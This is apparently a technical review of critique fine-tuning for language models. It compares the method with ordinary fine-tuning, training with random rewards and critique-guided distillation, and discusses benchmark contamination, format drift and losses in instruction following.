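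With the first study's GPT-4o critiques, CFT did better on the Llama model, reaching 43.5. It also raised the model's average by 5.5 points on three tests of science, theorems and general academic knowledge. Much of that gain came from MMLU-Pro, where ordinary SFT on WebInstruct gained nearly as much, so the critiques can't account for all of it.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also tested the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that Wang, Yue and Chen had released. It averaged 48.9 on five tests, compared with 50.3 in the original paper. The released model's high score is therefore reproducible, though this doesn't show what caused it.

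Very different kinds of training bring Qwen2.5-Math-7B to about the same score, which is another sign of elicitation. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three reinforcement learning recipes, they found averages between 40.3 and 43.4 on the six benchmarks used in the one-problem study. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version averaged 42.1, and CFT on one problem reached 42.2. The test settings weren't identical, but the simplest reading is that the base model largely determines how high such training can raise its scores.

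However, SFT on solutions to 40,900 problems didn't reach that level, scoring only 28.9. Elicitation can explain where the ability came from, but not why training on critiques brought it out and training on those solutions didn't.

### Training with random rewards

Research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) shows that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can improve with very little information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. They then replaced the usual reward for a correct answer with worse ones. The model scored 49.4 on MATH-500 before this training.

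| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. They mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. RLVR on one problem, which Wang, Nie and colleagues compared with CFT, also often failed to help models outside the Qwen family.

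Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, predicting the output itself because it could not run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 35% of the rest. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers.

According to the later version of *Spurious Rewards*, published in 2026, random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can move the probability of a token. With random rewards, the usual pushes up and down cancel out on average, leaving only a pull back towards the old probability whenever that probability moves by more than, say, 20%.

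In an example from Wu, Zhang and colleagues' *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a token with a probability of 0.5 can pass the clipping limit in either direction, at 0.4 or 0.6, so the upward and downward pulls balance. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the upward pull is left, so tokens that were already likely become more likely. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model.

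CFT has neither rewards nor clipping, so it can't work in this way. But the result does show that a large gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weak evidence that the training taught it anything. The model can improve without any training. When Shao and colleagues made it begin each answer with a sentence proposing to use Python, its MATH-500 score rose by 15 points. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4 points compared with Qwen's default prompt. For comparison, CFT on one problem raised the MATH-500 score by 17.8 points measured from Wang, Nie and colleagues' starting score, or 12.1 points measured from Hochlehnert and colleagues'.

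Chandak, Goel and Prabhu take this criticism further in an online analysis of seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and the paper on RLVR with one problem. They found that most of the papers underreported the model's score before training, and that in quite a few cases the model did worse after training when tested properly. They argue that better prompts, sampling settings and methods for reading the final answer could match the reported gains. The same objection applies to CFT, since its base model scored 27.3 in one set of tests and 32.7 in another.

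### Did the model remember the test questions?

A more serious possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave it the first part of each problem and had it continue the text. In one example, they gave a related general model, Qwen2.5-7B, only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question exactly, with "$2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power?", and gave the correct answer, 7.

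Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If CFT had mainly helped Qwen recall such problems, Qwen's scores should have risen most on the tests it had memorized best.

| Test | Rest of problem recalled | Before (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | After one-problem CFT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
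| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 64.3 | 76.4 | 12.1 |
| AMC23 | 42.2% | 56.2 | 63.4 | 7.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.7 | 18.8 | −1.9 |
| Minerva-Math | 0.4% | 17.3 | 40.4 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 8.7 | 14.6 | 5.9 |
| OlympiadBench | – | 29.0 | 39.3 | 10.3 |

The gains were larger on the tests that the model showed less sign of having memorised. They averaged 14.5 points on Minerva-Math and AIME 2025, compared with 5.8 on the three tests with clear signs of memorisation. The largest gain by far was on Minerva-Math, where the model could complete only one of the 272 problems in the recall test. These comparisons are rough, because different teams measured the scores before and after training, and Wu and colleagues used an 83-problem version of AMC23 for the recall test. Even so, memorisation looks like a poor explanation for most of CFT's gain.

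*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a study of what changes inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with spurious rewards, disagrees about Minerva-Math and treats both it and MATH-500 as contaminated. But it selects these benchmarks because their scores changed most under that training, and a large change could have causes other than contamination. The word-for-word test, in turn, would miss problems that the model had read in a different wording. The two studies agree that Llama shows little sign of memorisation.

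Wu and colleagues also built a clean test from randomly generated arithmetic expressions. On these, RLVR with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random rewards produced no reliable gain. They conclude that memorisation explains the success of random rewards on MATH-500.

Others disagree. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that none of its training datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, and suggests that random rewards work mainly by making the model more confident in its existing answers. But the dataset comparison covers only the training problems, whereas Wu and colleagues' evidence concerns the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR's automatic checks, lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the base model as competing explanations, and considers the question open.

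A clean test like this would be very useful for CFT. AIME 2025 is the closest among the existing results, because the exam took place after Alibaba released the model. But the test is so short that a gain of 5.9 points amounts to fewer than two problems.

### Solutions inside the critiques

The one-problem study prompted teachers to provide a correct solution whenever the answer was wrong, so training on those critiques is partly ordinary SFT on the teachers' solutions.

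The solutions alone can't explain the one-problem result. They all solve the same wind problem, and SFT on the teachers' solutions to it made the model worse. If the model learned something from the teachers, it was more likely a method it could use on any problem, such as checking each step.

For the larger datasets, the evidence varies with the student model. Wang, Yue and Chen found that GPT-4o's critiques helped all three of their base models more than its solutions did. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that solutions helped their two tuned models more than critiques did when the same teacher wrote both.

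| Student | Teacher | Before | SFT on teacher's answers | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 41.3 | 43.7 | 41.5 |
| S1.1-3B | S1.1-32B | 39.7 | 41.7 | 38.9 |

Training on critiques beat training on solutions in the first study, which suggests that critiques teach more than the solutions they contain. But critiques lost in the second study, so they are not always better training data. The results may differ because base models need training that changes how they approach a problem, while tuned models benefit more from good examples. The weak SFT controls in the first study could also explain the difference.

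Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques by S1.1-32B, an open model. The trained model's five scores average 42.2, compared with 48.9 with GPT-4o's critiques. (The printed average of 46.9 again doesn't match the scores.) The largest difference was on Minerva-Math, at 27.9 against 45.2. A better teacher writes better solutions but also finds errors more reliably, so this result fits hidden distillation and studying errors equally well. Retraining on the critiques without their corrected solutions would separate the two explanations.

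### Does studying errors help?

Wang, Yue and Chen proposed CFT on the grounds that people learn by analysing mistakes as well as by copying good work. The benefit of using ten solvers and the lower score with a weaker teacher both fit this idea. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also found that, in critique-conditioned training, critiques of the student's actual mistakes worked better than critiques from unrelated problems.

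Other results fit less well with the idea that models improve by learning to find errors. About a fifth of the critiques in the first study contained errors, and the model still improved. CFT also did not make it a dependable critic. When Wang, Yue and Chen had models critique and revise their own answers, the models did worse than when they simply answered, because they missed real mistakes and objected to correct work.

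*Spurious Rewards* recommends including random rewards as a control in reinforcement learning experiments. The equivalent for CFT would be to shuffle the critiques so that each accompanies a solution it wasn't written for, or to reverse their verdicts. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved just as much, the critiques' judgements could not be responsible for the gain.

The best evidence that critiques do more than bring out Qwen's existing abilities comes from the small Llama model in the one-problem study. That model had already been tuned, and a larger Llama model showed little sign of having memorised the tests. Training on one problem raised the small model's average score by 1.5 points with RLVR and 4.2 points with CFT. On MATH-500, CFT raised its score by 8.2 points, or 41 more problems solved. That gain is too large to be explained by a few lucky answers, but it comes from a single training run.

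## How does critique training relate to instruction tuning, and does it weaken instruction following?

Critique fine-tuning (CFT) is instruction tuning with a single instruction, which is to critique a given solution. It makes a base model slightly better at following instructions, much as ordinary fine-tuning does. But it can weaken this ability in an instruct model, which has already been trained to follow instructions. In one test, CFT lowered such a model's score by more than a quarter on IFEval, which measures how well models follow checkable instructions.

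### One instruction for every record

A record for instruction tuning contains an instruction $i$, often some material $u$ to apply it to, and a response $r$. Training raises $\log p_\theta(r \mid i, u)$. CFT is the special case

$$i = \text{"critique this solution"}, \qquad u = (x, y), \qquad r = c,$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the noisy answer and $c$ the critique. The loss and the masking are the same, so a developer could add CFT's 50,000 records to an ordinary instruction tuning set and train on everything with the same code.

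Ordinary instruction tuning uses varied instructions, such as requests for translations or summaries, so the model has to read the instruction to predict the response. In critique fine-tuning (CFT), the instruction never changes, so it carries no information. No training example penalises the model for writing a critique when the user wanted something else, so format drift is a risk.

CFT also differs from instruction tuning in purpose. Developers normally include critiques in an instruction tuning set because they expect users to ask for critiques, whereas CFT is meant to make the model better at solving problems.

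### Earlier datasets for training critics

Before 2025, researchers mostly used critique data to train critics. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu et al., 2023) collected critiques written by people, while *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) and *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to write them. The MultiCritique dataset (Lan et al., 2024) merged critiques from four models.

| Project | Critiques | Model trained | How the researchers tested the critic |
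|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd | About 8,000, from web forums and paid annotators | LLaMA-7B | People and GPT-4 compared its critiques with other models' |
| UltraFeedback | About 256,000, by GPT-4 | LLaMA2-13B | GPT-4 rated its critiques |
| Prometheus | 100,000, by GPT-4 | Llama-2-Chat, 7B and 13B | Agreement with scores from people and from GPT-4 |
| MultiCritique | 32,100, by four models, merged by GPT-4 | InternLM2-7B-Chat | Agreement with human scores, detection of wrong answers, and quality of revisions based on its critiques |

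Wang, Yu and colleagues trained Shepherd on data from Stack Exchange and Reddit, treating posts as questions, comments as answers, and replies to those comments as critiques. They looked for replies that contained phrases such as "disagree" or "you're right", or after which the commenter had edited the answer. A reply that alleged an error also needed more votes than the answer it criticised. These critiques were informative but not always polite, and one about Internet Explorer begins "You are obviously wrong". Paid annotators, who could see a correct answer, wrote another 1,317 critiques at a quoted price of $8 each.

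People preferred Shepherd's critiques to those of ChatGPT, a much larger model, about half the time. Shepherd made more useful suggestions but gave the wrong verdict more often.

Wang, Yu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was a poor judge of critiques when it rated them one at a time. It gave critiques by Alpaca, an early instruct model, an average of 4.7 out of 7, which would mean that most had the right verdict, while people gave them less than 3. GPT-4 agreed more closely with people when it compared two critiques side by side. Cui and colleagues evaluated UltraFeedback's critic with GPT-4 ratings, so there is reason for caution about their results.

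UltraFeedback contains about 64,000 instructions, each answered by four models from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored the answers and, in a separate step, wrote a critique of each one, with instructions to act as a tutor and suggest improvements without proposing an answer. A similar instruction for mathematics would be one way to get the solution-free critiques needed to test CFT for hidden distillation.

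Prometheus differs from CFT in the critic's input. Kim and colleagues gave the critic the instruction, the response, a scoring rubric and a reference answer that deserved full marks. The critic wrote feedback and a score from 1 to 5. On 45 items, none of which involved mathematics or code, its scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human judges' scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4.

On a test built in the same way as the training data, the 7B critic's correlation with GPT-4's scores fell from 0.860 to 0.642 when Kim and colleagues left out the reference answer. They explain that the reference spares the critic from having to solve the task itself. Sparing the student this work would probably be a drawback in CFT, which provides no reference answer, because solving the task may be the practice that helps.

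MultiCritique's training objective is closer to CFT's. The critic gets only a question and a response. It then writes a description of the task, a list of criteria and usually a reference answer, followed by the critique. The loss covers all of this text.

Lan and colleagues also trained the same model on several critique sets and tested how well it told right answers from wrong ones on CriticBench, a set of 3,825 reasoning problems with answers to judge. The score is F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

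| Training data | CriticBench F1 |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's ordinary instruction tuning | 24.7 |
| Prometheus's data | 49.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 58.7 |
| Auto-J, another set of GPT-4 critiques | 67.8 |
| MultiCritique | 75.2 |

The low starting score shows that ordinary instruction tuning doesn't necessarily produce a good critic. Dataset size wasn't decisive, since MultiCritique beat UltraFeedback, which is eight times as large. The comparison puts Prometheus's data at a disadvantage, because CriticBench has no rubrics or reference answers, and Lan and colleagues had to move these from the input to the target. Merging four models' critiques seems to explain little of MultiCritique's lead. In a separate experiment, GPT-4 rated the critic's feedback 5.17 out of 10 after training on merged critiques and 5.07 after training on GPT-4's critiques alone.

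More recent work, including CFT, uses critiques in other ways. *Text2Grad* (2025), a method for reinforcement learning from written feedback, adds new annotations to UltraFeedback's data. Each contains a one-paragraph critique and exact quotations of the best and worst phrases in the response, so the feedback applies to particular words instead of the whole answer.

Work on critics had already shown signs of format drift. When people preferred a critique by GPT-4 to one by Prometheus, the main reason was that Prometheus's was too harsh. Kim and colleagues suspect that training only on evaluation had turned the model into "an evaluator rather than a generator". Wang, Yu and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem in SelFee, which was trained on answers and revisions as well as feedback. It sometimes answered the question when asked to criticise an existing answer.

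### Gains for a base model

Wang, Yue and Chen tested instruction following with IFEval and MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations. In MT-Bench, a strong model grades the tested model's responses out of 10. They started from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The IFEval figures below give the percentage of individual instructions the model followed under strict scoring.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval | MT-Bench |
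|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 4.79 |
| SFT on original WebInstruct answers | 31.5 | 5.23 |
| SFT on verified answers | 32.8 | 5.41 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's answers | 32.5 | 5.38 |
| Alibaba's instruction tuning | 33.3 | 5.49 |
| CFT | 33.5 | 6.49 |

The IFEval results don't support Wang, Yue and Chen's conclusion that CFT produces strong instruction following without conventional instruction tuning. After CFT, the model still failed to follow two instructions out of three. It scored 0.2 points higher than Alibaba's official instruct model, a difference of about two instructions out of more than 800, and the plain SFT models were close behind. Every kind of fine-tuning raised the score by five to seven points, perhaps because the base model hadn't yet learned to write a complete, orderly response.

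The lead on MT-Bench is much larger, a full point over the official model. GPT-4o's style can't easily explain it, because SFT on GPT-4o's own answers reached only 5.38. Some of the lead may come from the CFT model's improvement in mathematics and reasoning, which some of the conversations involve. The grader may also have scored its responses higher for their form, as GPT-4 did with some of the critiques in the Shepherd study. Human ratings of the same responses would help separate these explanations.

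### Losses for an instruct model

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. They trained it on the 50,000 GPT-4o critiques that Wang, Yue and Chen had released. In the table, the mathematics score is an average over five tests, BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HumanEval tests the writing of short Python programs.

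| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics | IFEval | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 76.9 | 48.3 | 59.7 |
| SFT on WebInstruct answers | 35.5 | 76.6 | 48.0 | 57.8 |
| SFT on a larger Llama model's answers | 43.7 | 77.5 | 47.0 | 58.7 |
| CFT on GPT-4o's critiques | 43.5 | 55.6 | 44.2 | 60.3 |

CFT lowered the IFEval score by 21.3 points, far more than chance could explain on a test with 541 prompts. Neither kind of SFT caused a similar drop. SFT on the unchecked web answers made the model worse at mathematics but barely changed its instruction following, while CFT did the reverse.

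The form of the targets may explain this pattern. Both SFT sets contain answers to questions, so the model still trains on the kind of response users want, even when the answers are wrong. CFT trains it to write critiques instead. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues blame format drift and say that CFT "severely degrades general capabilities", but most of their results are milder than that. The model lost 4.1 points on BBH, 2.8 on a test of multi-step reasoning and 0.5 on a test of common misconceptions. It gained slightly on HumanEval and 2.2 points in mathematics.

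A low IFEval score doesn't show what went wrong in the responses. Suppose a user asks for a product description of at least 200 words without commas. A model with severe format drift might start by judging whether an imagined description is correct. A model with milder drift might write a sensible description but stop after 90 words, because it has learned to write brief explanations. The model could also have lost some of its ability to track such requirements in any format, which would be forgetting.

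CFT's poor IFEval result is one of Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' main arguments for their rival method. Still, they used the CFT researchers' own data for this test, so it is hard to blame the result on bad critiques. The comparison is weaker because the training sets differ in size and teacher as well as in form. A cleaner test would compare CFT and SFT on the same 50,000 questions, with GPT-4o writing both the critiques and the answers.

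### How both results can be right

The two studies started from models that differed greatly in how well they already followed instructions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B followed about a quarter of the instructions before training, so learning to write any kind of coherent response could help it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already learned to adjust its responses to many different requests, and training on thousands of records with one kind of response could weaken that behavior.

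The models also differ in family and in their training on mathematics, and the researchers used different training settings. IFEval also has several scoring methods, so score changes within each study are more informative than score differences between studies. To test the explanation, researchers could train a base model and the instruct model made from it on the same CFT data, with the same settings, and measure both on IFEval before and after.

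### Learning rate and the early rise in loss

CFT's average score fell at a higher learning rate, and the change varied greatly from test to test. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 100,000 critiques by a larger Llama model.

| Test | CFT at 1 × 10⁻⁶ | CFT at 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 51.8 | 33.4 |
| Minerva-Math | 32.7 | 10.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.8 | 82.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.7 | 10.1 |
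| AMC23 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| TheoremQA | 28.5 | 16.1 |
| Average | 39.3 | 30.1 |

The higher rate cut the Minerva-Math score by more than two thirds but hardly affected GSM8K, so the model could evidently still do school arithmetic. It may have become worse at harder reasoning or stopped writing its answers in a form the grading program could read. With critique-conditioned training, the average score fell by only 2.6 points at the higher rate.

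Wang, Yue and Chen got good results at the higher rate, but Kapusuzoglu and colleagues made about 16 times as many updates, so the higher rate may still suit a shorter run.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute CFT's loss of instruction following to its objective, not to badly chosen settings. The learning-rate comparison can't establish this, because it covers six reasoning tests but not IFEval. If anything, a nine-point difference between two ordinary learning rates suggests that settings matter a good deal. A run with fewer updates might have preserved more instruction following, though perhaps with a smaller gain in mathematics.

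Their other evidence for format drift is a spike in the training loss near the start of CFT, after which the loss settles and declines. They attribute the spike to the sudden switch from answering questions to criticising answers. The loss declined more smoothly in critique-conditioned training.

The spike is consistent with format drift but is weak evidence for it. It shows that the model predicted the critiques poorly at first, as it would with many unfamiliar kinds of text. A model can also learn a new format without losing an old one. In addition, the two loss curves measure predictions of different texts, and a refined answer may be easier to predict when the draft and critique are already in the input.

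### Mixing critiques with ordinary answers

A natural remedy for format drift is to add ordinary question-answer pairs to the training data. Wang, Yue and Chen tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 50,000 good solutions from AceMath, a large mathematics dataset. In one run they mixed the solutions with the critiques, and in another they trained on the critiques first and then on the solutions. The scores are averages over the same six mathematics tests as in their main experiment.

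| Training data | Average |
|---|---|
| Critiques only | 57.1 |
| Critiques and AceMath solutions, mixed | 54.8 |
| Critiques, then AceMath solutions | 51.6 |
| AceMath solutions only | 49.7 |

They conclude that imitating solutions may conflict with learning to critique. For the mixed run, this conclusion relies heavily on a small drop in the average score. The model solved one fewer AIME problem and two fewer AMC problems, which account for about 60% of that drop. It lost between 1.0 and 1.5 points on each of the four larger tests.

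The loss from training in sequence is easier to believe. The MATH score fell by 4.0 points and the Minerva-Math score by 6.9, and the final average was only 1.9 points above that of SFT on the solutions alone. The second stage seems to have undone much of the gain from CFT. A developer who plans to run CFT on a base model and then tune it to follow instructions should therefore measure the mathematics gain again after the second stage.

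These scores don't show whether mixing protects instruction following. AceMath's solutions would give a model practice at answering mathematics questions, but little at obeying a word limit or writing in a required data format. Mixing in varied general instructions, including some about format, would make more sense for an instruct model. If that kept the IFEval score near its starting level, a loss of two points in mathematics might be worth accepting.

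### What to check before and after training

A developer starting with a base model can expect CFT to do little harm to instruction following, and the sensible comparison is with SFT on answers from the same teacher. With an instruct model, the developer should record its IFEval score before training, along with the scoring method and prompt format, because a change in either could hide a loss or create a false one. It also helps to save the model's responses to a few dozen ordinary requests, such as writing an email or summarising a page, and compare them with its responses after training.

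A short trial with two or three learning rates costs little compared with collecting the critiques. The developer should save checkpoints throughout training and test each on both mathematics and instruction following. Wang, Yue and Chen chose their checkpoints by MATH-500 score alone, a method that could favour a model that gained one point in mathematics but lost ten on IFEval.

After training, format drift may be easy to spot. GPT-4o ended its critiques with a "Conclusion" and a verdict, so a text search can count how often the trained model does the same without being asked for a critique. Finding milder drift requires reading the responses that failed IFEval. If the model does well again when the prompt includes two or three examples of the desired format, it can probably still follow instructions and has only changed its default way of responding. If the examples don't help, it has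 more likely forgotten how, and the developer may need to go back to an earlier copy or add general instructions to the training data.

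## Is it better to train a model to use critiques than to write them?

Training a model to use critiques is probably better than training it to write them if the model already follows instructions. In most direct comparisons, training on answers improved using critiques works better than training on the critiques themselves. Training on improved answers has a smaller advantage over copying a teacher's answers, and much of that advantage comes from a few competition problems.

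### Critique-guided distillation

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues call their version of critique-conditioned training critique-guided distillation (CGD). The student trains on 100,000 records, each with a question $x$, the student's own draft $y'$, the teacher's critique $c$ and the teacher's refined answer $\hat y$. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\log S_\theta(\hat y \mid x, y', c),$$

where $S_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to the refined answer. The student writes all its drafts before training starts, so the critiques deal with mistakes that this particular model makes.

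In one printed record, the problem is to find the mass of a quantity of nitride, a charged form of nitrogen, that contains 2.408 × 10²⁴ electrons. The student divides by 7, the number of electrons in a neutral nitrogen atom, and gets 80.33 grams. In its critique, the teacher explains that each nitride ion has gained three electrons and so has ten, then redoes the whole calculation and gets 5.6 grams. It misses the student's second mistake, a multiplication that is wrong by a factor of ten. The refined answer repeats the teacher's calculation more tidily.

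The prompt told the teacher to guide the student without directly giving the full answer. In this record the critique gives it anyway, so the student could predict much of its target by copying numbers from the input. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues argue that the student isn't copying, since critiques and refined answers share only 5.7% of their two-word sequences. But the teacher wrote both texts, so the overlap is weak evidence of what the student learned from them.

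### Why would it help when the critique is gone?

At test time the student sees only the question. Training has raised $S_\theta(\hat y \mid x, y', c)$, but the test score depends on $S_\theta(\hat y \mid x)$, and the loss doesn't guarantee that raising the first will raise the second. In the jacket example, the student might learn to calculate the tax on €60 when a critique tells it to, which wouldn't help a user who supplies only the question.

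Kapusuzoglu and colleagues offer two reasons why a student trained to use critiques might keep its gain when it answers without them. First, the same parameters process the question in both cases, and a student that has to use critiques of many different mistakes may learn to notice the features of a question that lead to mistakes. Second, practice at correcting drafts may make the student reason more carefully when it works alone. They present this as an intuition, not a proof.

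The study's main evidence for more careful reasoning is that the answers got longer. On AIME 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 477 words per problem before training and 2,110 after. When it always chose the most likely next token, it solved one of the 30 problems before training and five after. However, the training targets were worked solutions by a much larger teacher model, and a student model may learn to write longer answers from those with or without critiques. The study doesn't report answer lengths for a student trained on the teacher's solutions alone.

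Results with repeated attempts suggest that the student could already solve many of these problems before training. With eight attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the untrained model solved 18.9% at least once and the CGD model solved 23.3%. With 32 attempts, they solved 36.7% and 37.8%. Training seems mostly to have reduced the number of attempts needed, as one would expect from elicitation. On AIME 2025, the CGD model still led after 32 attempts, 20.0% to 12.2%, but the difference is about two problems.

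They also found that including a critique in the input made the training gradient, which determines how the parameters change, 27% smaller on average. They interpret this as a sign that the critique provides a more direct learning signal. A critique that contains the answer would have the same effect, because it leaves the student less to work out.

### How CGD compares with other fine-tuning

The averages below cover five mathematics tests. In the Qwen row, AIME 2024 replaces GSM8K, and S1.1-32B was the teacher for both methods.

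| Student | Before | SFT on teacher's answers | CFT | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.3 | 43.7 | 41.5 | 46.9 |
| S1.1-3B | 39.7 | 41.7 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 26.2 | – | 28.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 30.5 | – | 31.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | – | 42.2 | 49.0 |

These averages are again calculated from the individual test scores. The printed averages overstate CGD's gain on S1.1-3B (10.7 points instead of 6.4) and understate its lead over CFT on Qwen (2.1 points instead of 6.8).

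CGD beat CFT on every student model. It also beat SFT on the teacher's answers, the more demanding comparison, by 3.2 points on Llama and 4.3 on S1.1-3B. On Llama, CGD solved four more AMC23 problems than SFT, which accounts for over 60% of its lead. Without AMC23, the lead shrinks to 1.6 points on Llama and 2.3 on S1.1-3B.

The Qwen result depends much less on small tests. CGD beat CFT by 48.5 to 27.9 on Minerva-Math and by 79.6 to 71.6 on MATH-500. But CGD trains the student on solutions from S1.1-32B, a very good solver that scores 92.9 on MATH-500. SFT on those solutions might have done nearly as well, and nobody reports that control for Qwen.

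With stronger teachers, the two methods scored almost the same on Qwen. CGD averaged 50.4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CFT averaged 48.9 with GPT-4o, and three competition problems account for the whole difference. A developer with an excellent critic may therefore lose little by training a base model to write critiques. CGD looks like the safer choice when the teacher solves problems well but writes weaker critiques.

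Part of CFT's deficit may come from the form of its answers. One question is whether a graph can have nine vertices with 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 connections, and it requires the answer "True" or "False". The CFT model ended with "Conclusion: right", which a grading program could count as wrong. The CGD model got the point by correctly answering "True", but its argument was invalid because it claimed that the three vertices with one connection each form a triangle, which would give each of them two. CGD does avoid CFT's large loss on IFEval, where Llama trained with CGD stayed within a point of its starting score.

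The choice of questions also matters. With MetaMathQA in place of WebInstruct, Llama averaged 43.4 after SFT on the teacher's answers, 45.5 after CFT and 47.0 after CGD. Llama was already tuned, yet it learned more here from writing critiques than from copying answers, so its poor result on WebInstruct doesn't hold for every set of questions. CGD still led on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, but CFT was ahead on Minerva-Math and GSM8K.

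CGD requires the teacher to write two texts for every question. For one run with 50,000 records, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues report about 40 GPU-hours for generating the data and 8 for training on it.

### What happens when only the critique changes

The most careful experiment on CGD is close to the shuffled-critique control that CFT still lacks. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues built three training sets from about 10,000 problems, with identical questions, drafts and refined answers. The first set paired each draft with its own critique, the second with a real critique of an answer to an unrelated problem, and the third with the same generic statement that the answer was incorrect and request for a corrected solution. They trained on each set with three seeds.

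| Critique in the input | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for this draft | 55.5 ± 0.6 | 31.7 ± 1.4 | 12.2 ± 1.9 |
| Taken from another problem | 53.3 ± 0.5 | 18.3 ± 1.7 | 6.7 ± 0.0 |
| Generic | 54.0 ± 0.4 | 26.7 ± 1.4 | 7.8 ± 1.9 |

The relevant critiques did best on all three tests. This is good evidence that their content affects what the student learns, because the three rows should be about the same if only the teacher's answers mattered. On GSM8K, all three versions scored between 85.5 and 85.7, barely above the untrained Llama model's 85.3.

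The differences are small in absolute terms. With relevant critiques instead of the generic text, models solved two more AMC23 problems, between one and two more AIME problems, and seven or eight more of the 500 MATH problems. The ± figures measure variation between training runs but not the uncertainty from having so few questions, which is about 7 points for a score near 30% on AMC23. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because all the models answered the same questions, but the exact size of the effect is unclear.

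Most of the gain on MATH-500 came without useful critiques. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 50.6 before training. Training with the generic text raised the score to 54.0, more than two thirds of the gain from training with relevant critiques.

Critiques from other problems were worse than no information, and left the AMC23 score below the untrained model's 22.5. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues conclude that mismatched critiques mislead the student. When critiques are generated in bulk, accidentally pairing them with the wrong questions could therefore seriously harm the student's performance.

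We can't tell from the experiment which part of a relevant critique helps. It could be the explanation of the mistake or, as in the nitride record, the corrected calculation.

In a cruder test, they left the critique out of the input and reported a "degradation" of up to 114% on AMC23. A score can't fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means that CGD scored 114% higher than the version without critiques. If CGD's score was the 37.5 from the main experiment, the other model scored 17.5, which is seven problems solved, compared with nine for the untrained model and 11 after ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers. Comparing CGD with such a weak control makes the critiques look more valuable than they are.

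### Should the drafts be wrong?

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that a student scored higher after training on equal numbers of right and wrong drafts, as judged by the teacher, than on either kind alone. The average score was 39.9 with the equal mix, 38.6 with only right drafts and 36.8 with only wrong ones. Each training set had 25,000 records.

The student seems to need critiques of both right and wrong answers to learn when an answer should change. Surprisingly, the set with only critiques of wrong answers did worst, even though it had the most mistakes to study. Its critiques were probably the most informative too. When another language model rated 20,000 of the critiques out of 5 for informativeness, those of wrong answers averaged 4.36 and those of right answers 3.71.

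Question difficulty could explain the result. Students tend to fail harder questions, and the teacher's refined answers to those are probably less reliable. A fairer test would use correct and incorrect draft answers to the same questions. For now, developers have no reason to throw away the correct drafts.

### Two earlier methods

The mismatch between training and test is avoidable. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) also used critiques to get better answers, but they trained the model to write those answers from the original input alone. They call this method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF).

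The task was to summarise Reddit posts. A model wrote a summary, and a paid annotator described its most important shortcoming. The model then wrote five refinements, and a scoring prompt was used to pick the one that best addressed the feedback. Training raises $\log p_\theta(s^* \mid d)$, where $d$ is the post and $s^*$ is the chosen summary. The feedback is never part of the training input, so it can help only by improving the target summary.

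After training on 5,000 refinements, GPT-3's summaries beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons. Training on the human summaries gave 28.9%, and on the model's first drafts 27.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the lead over training on human summaries may be due to chance. When Scheurer and colleagues generated 64 summaries from the model trained on refinements and picked the best with a reward model, the win rate reached 50.8%.

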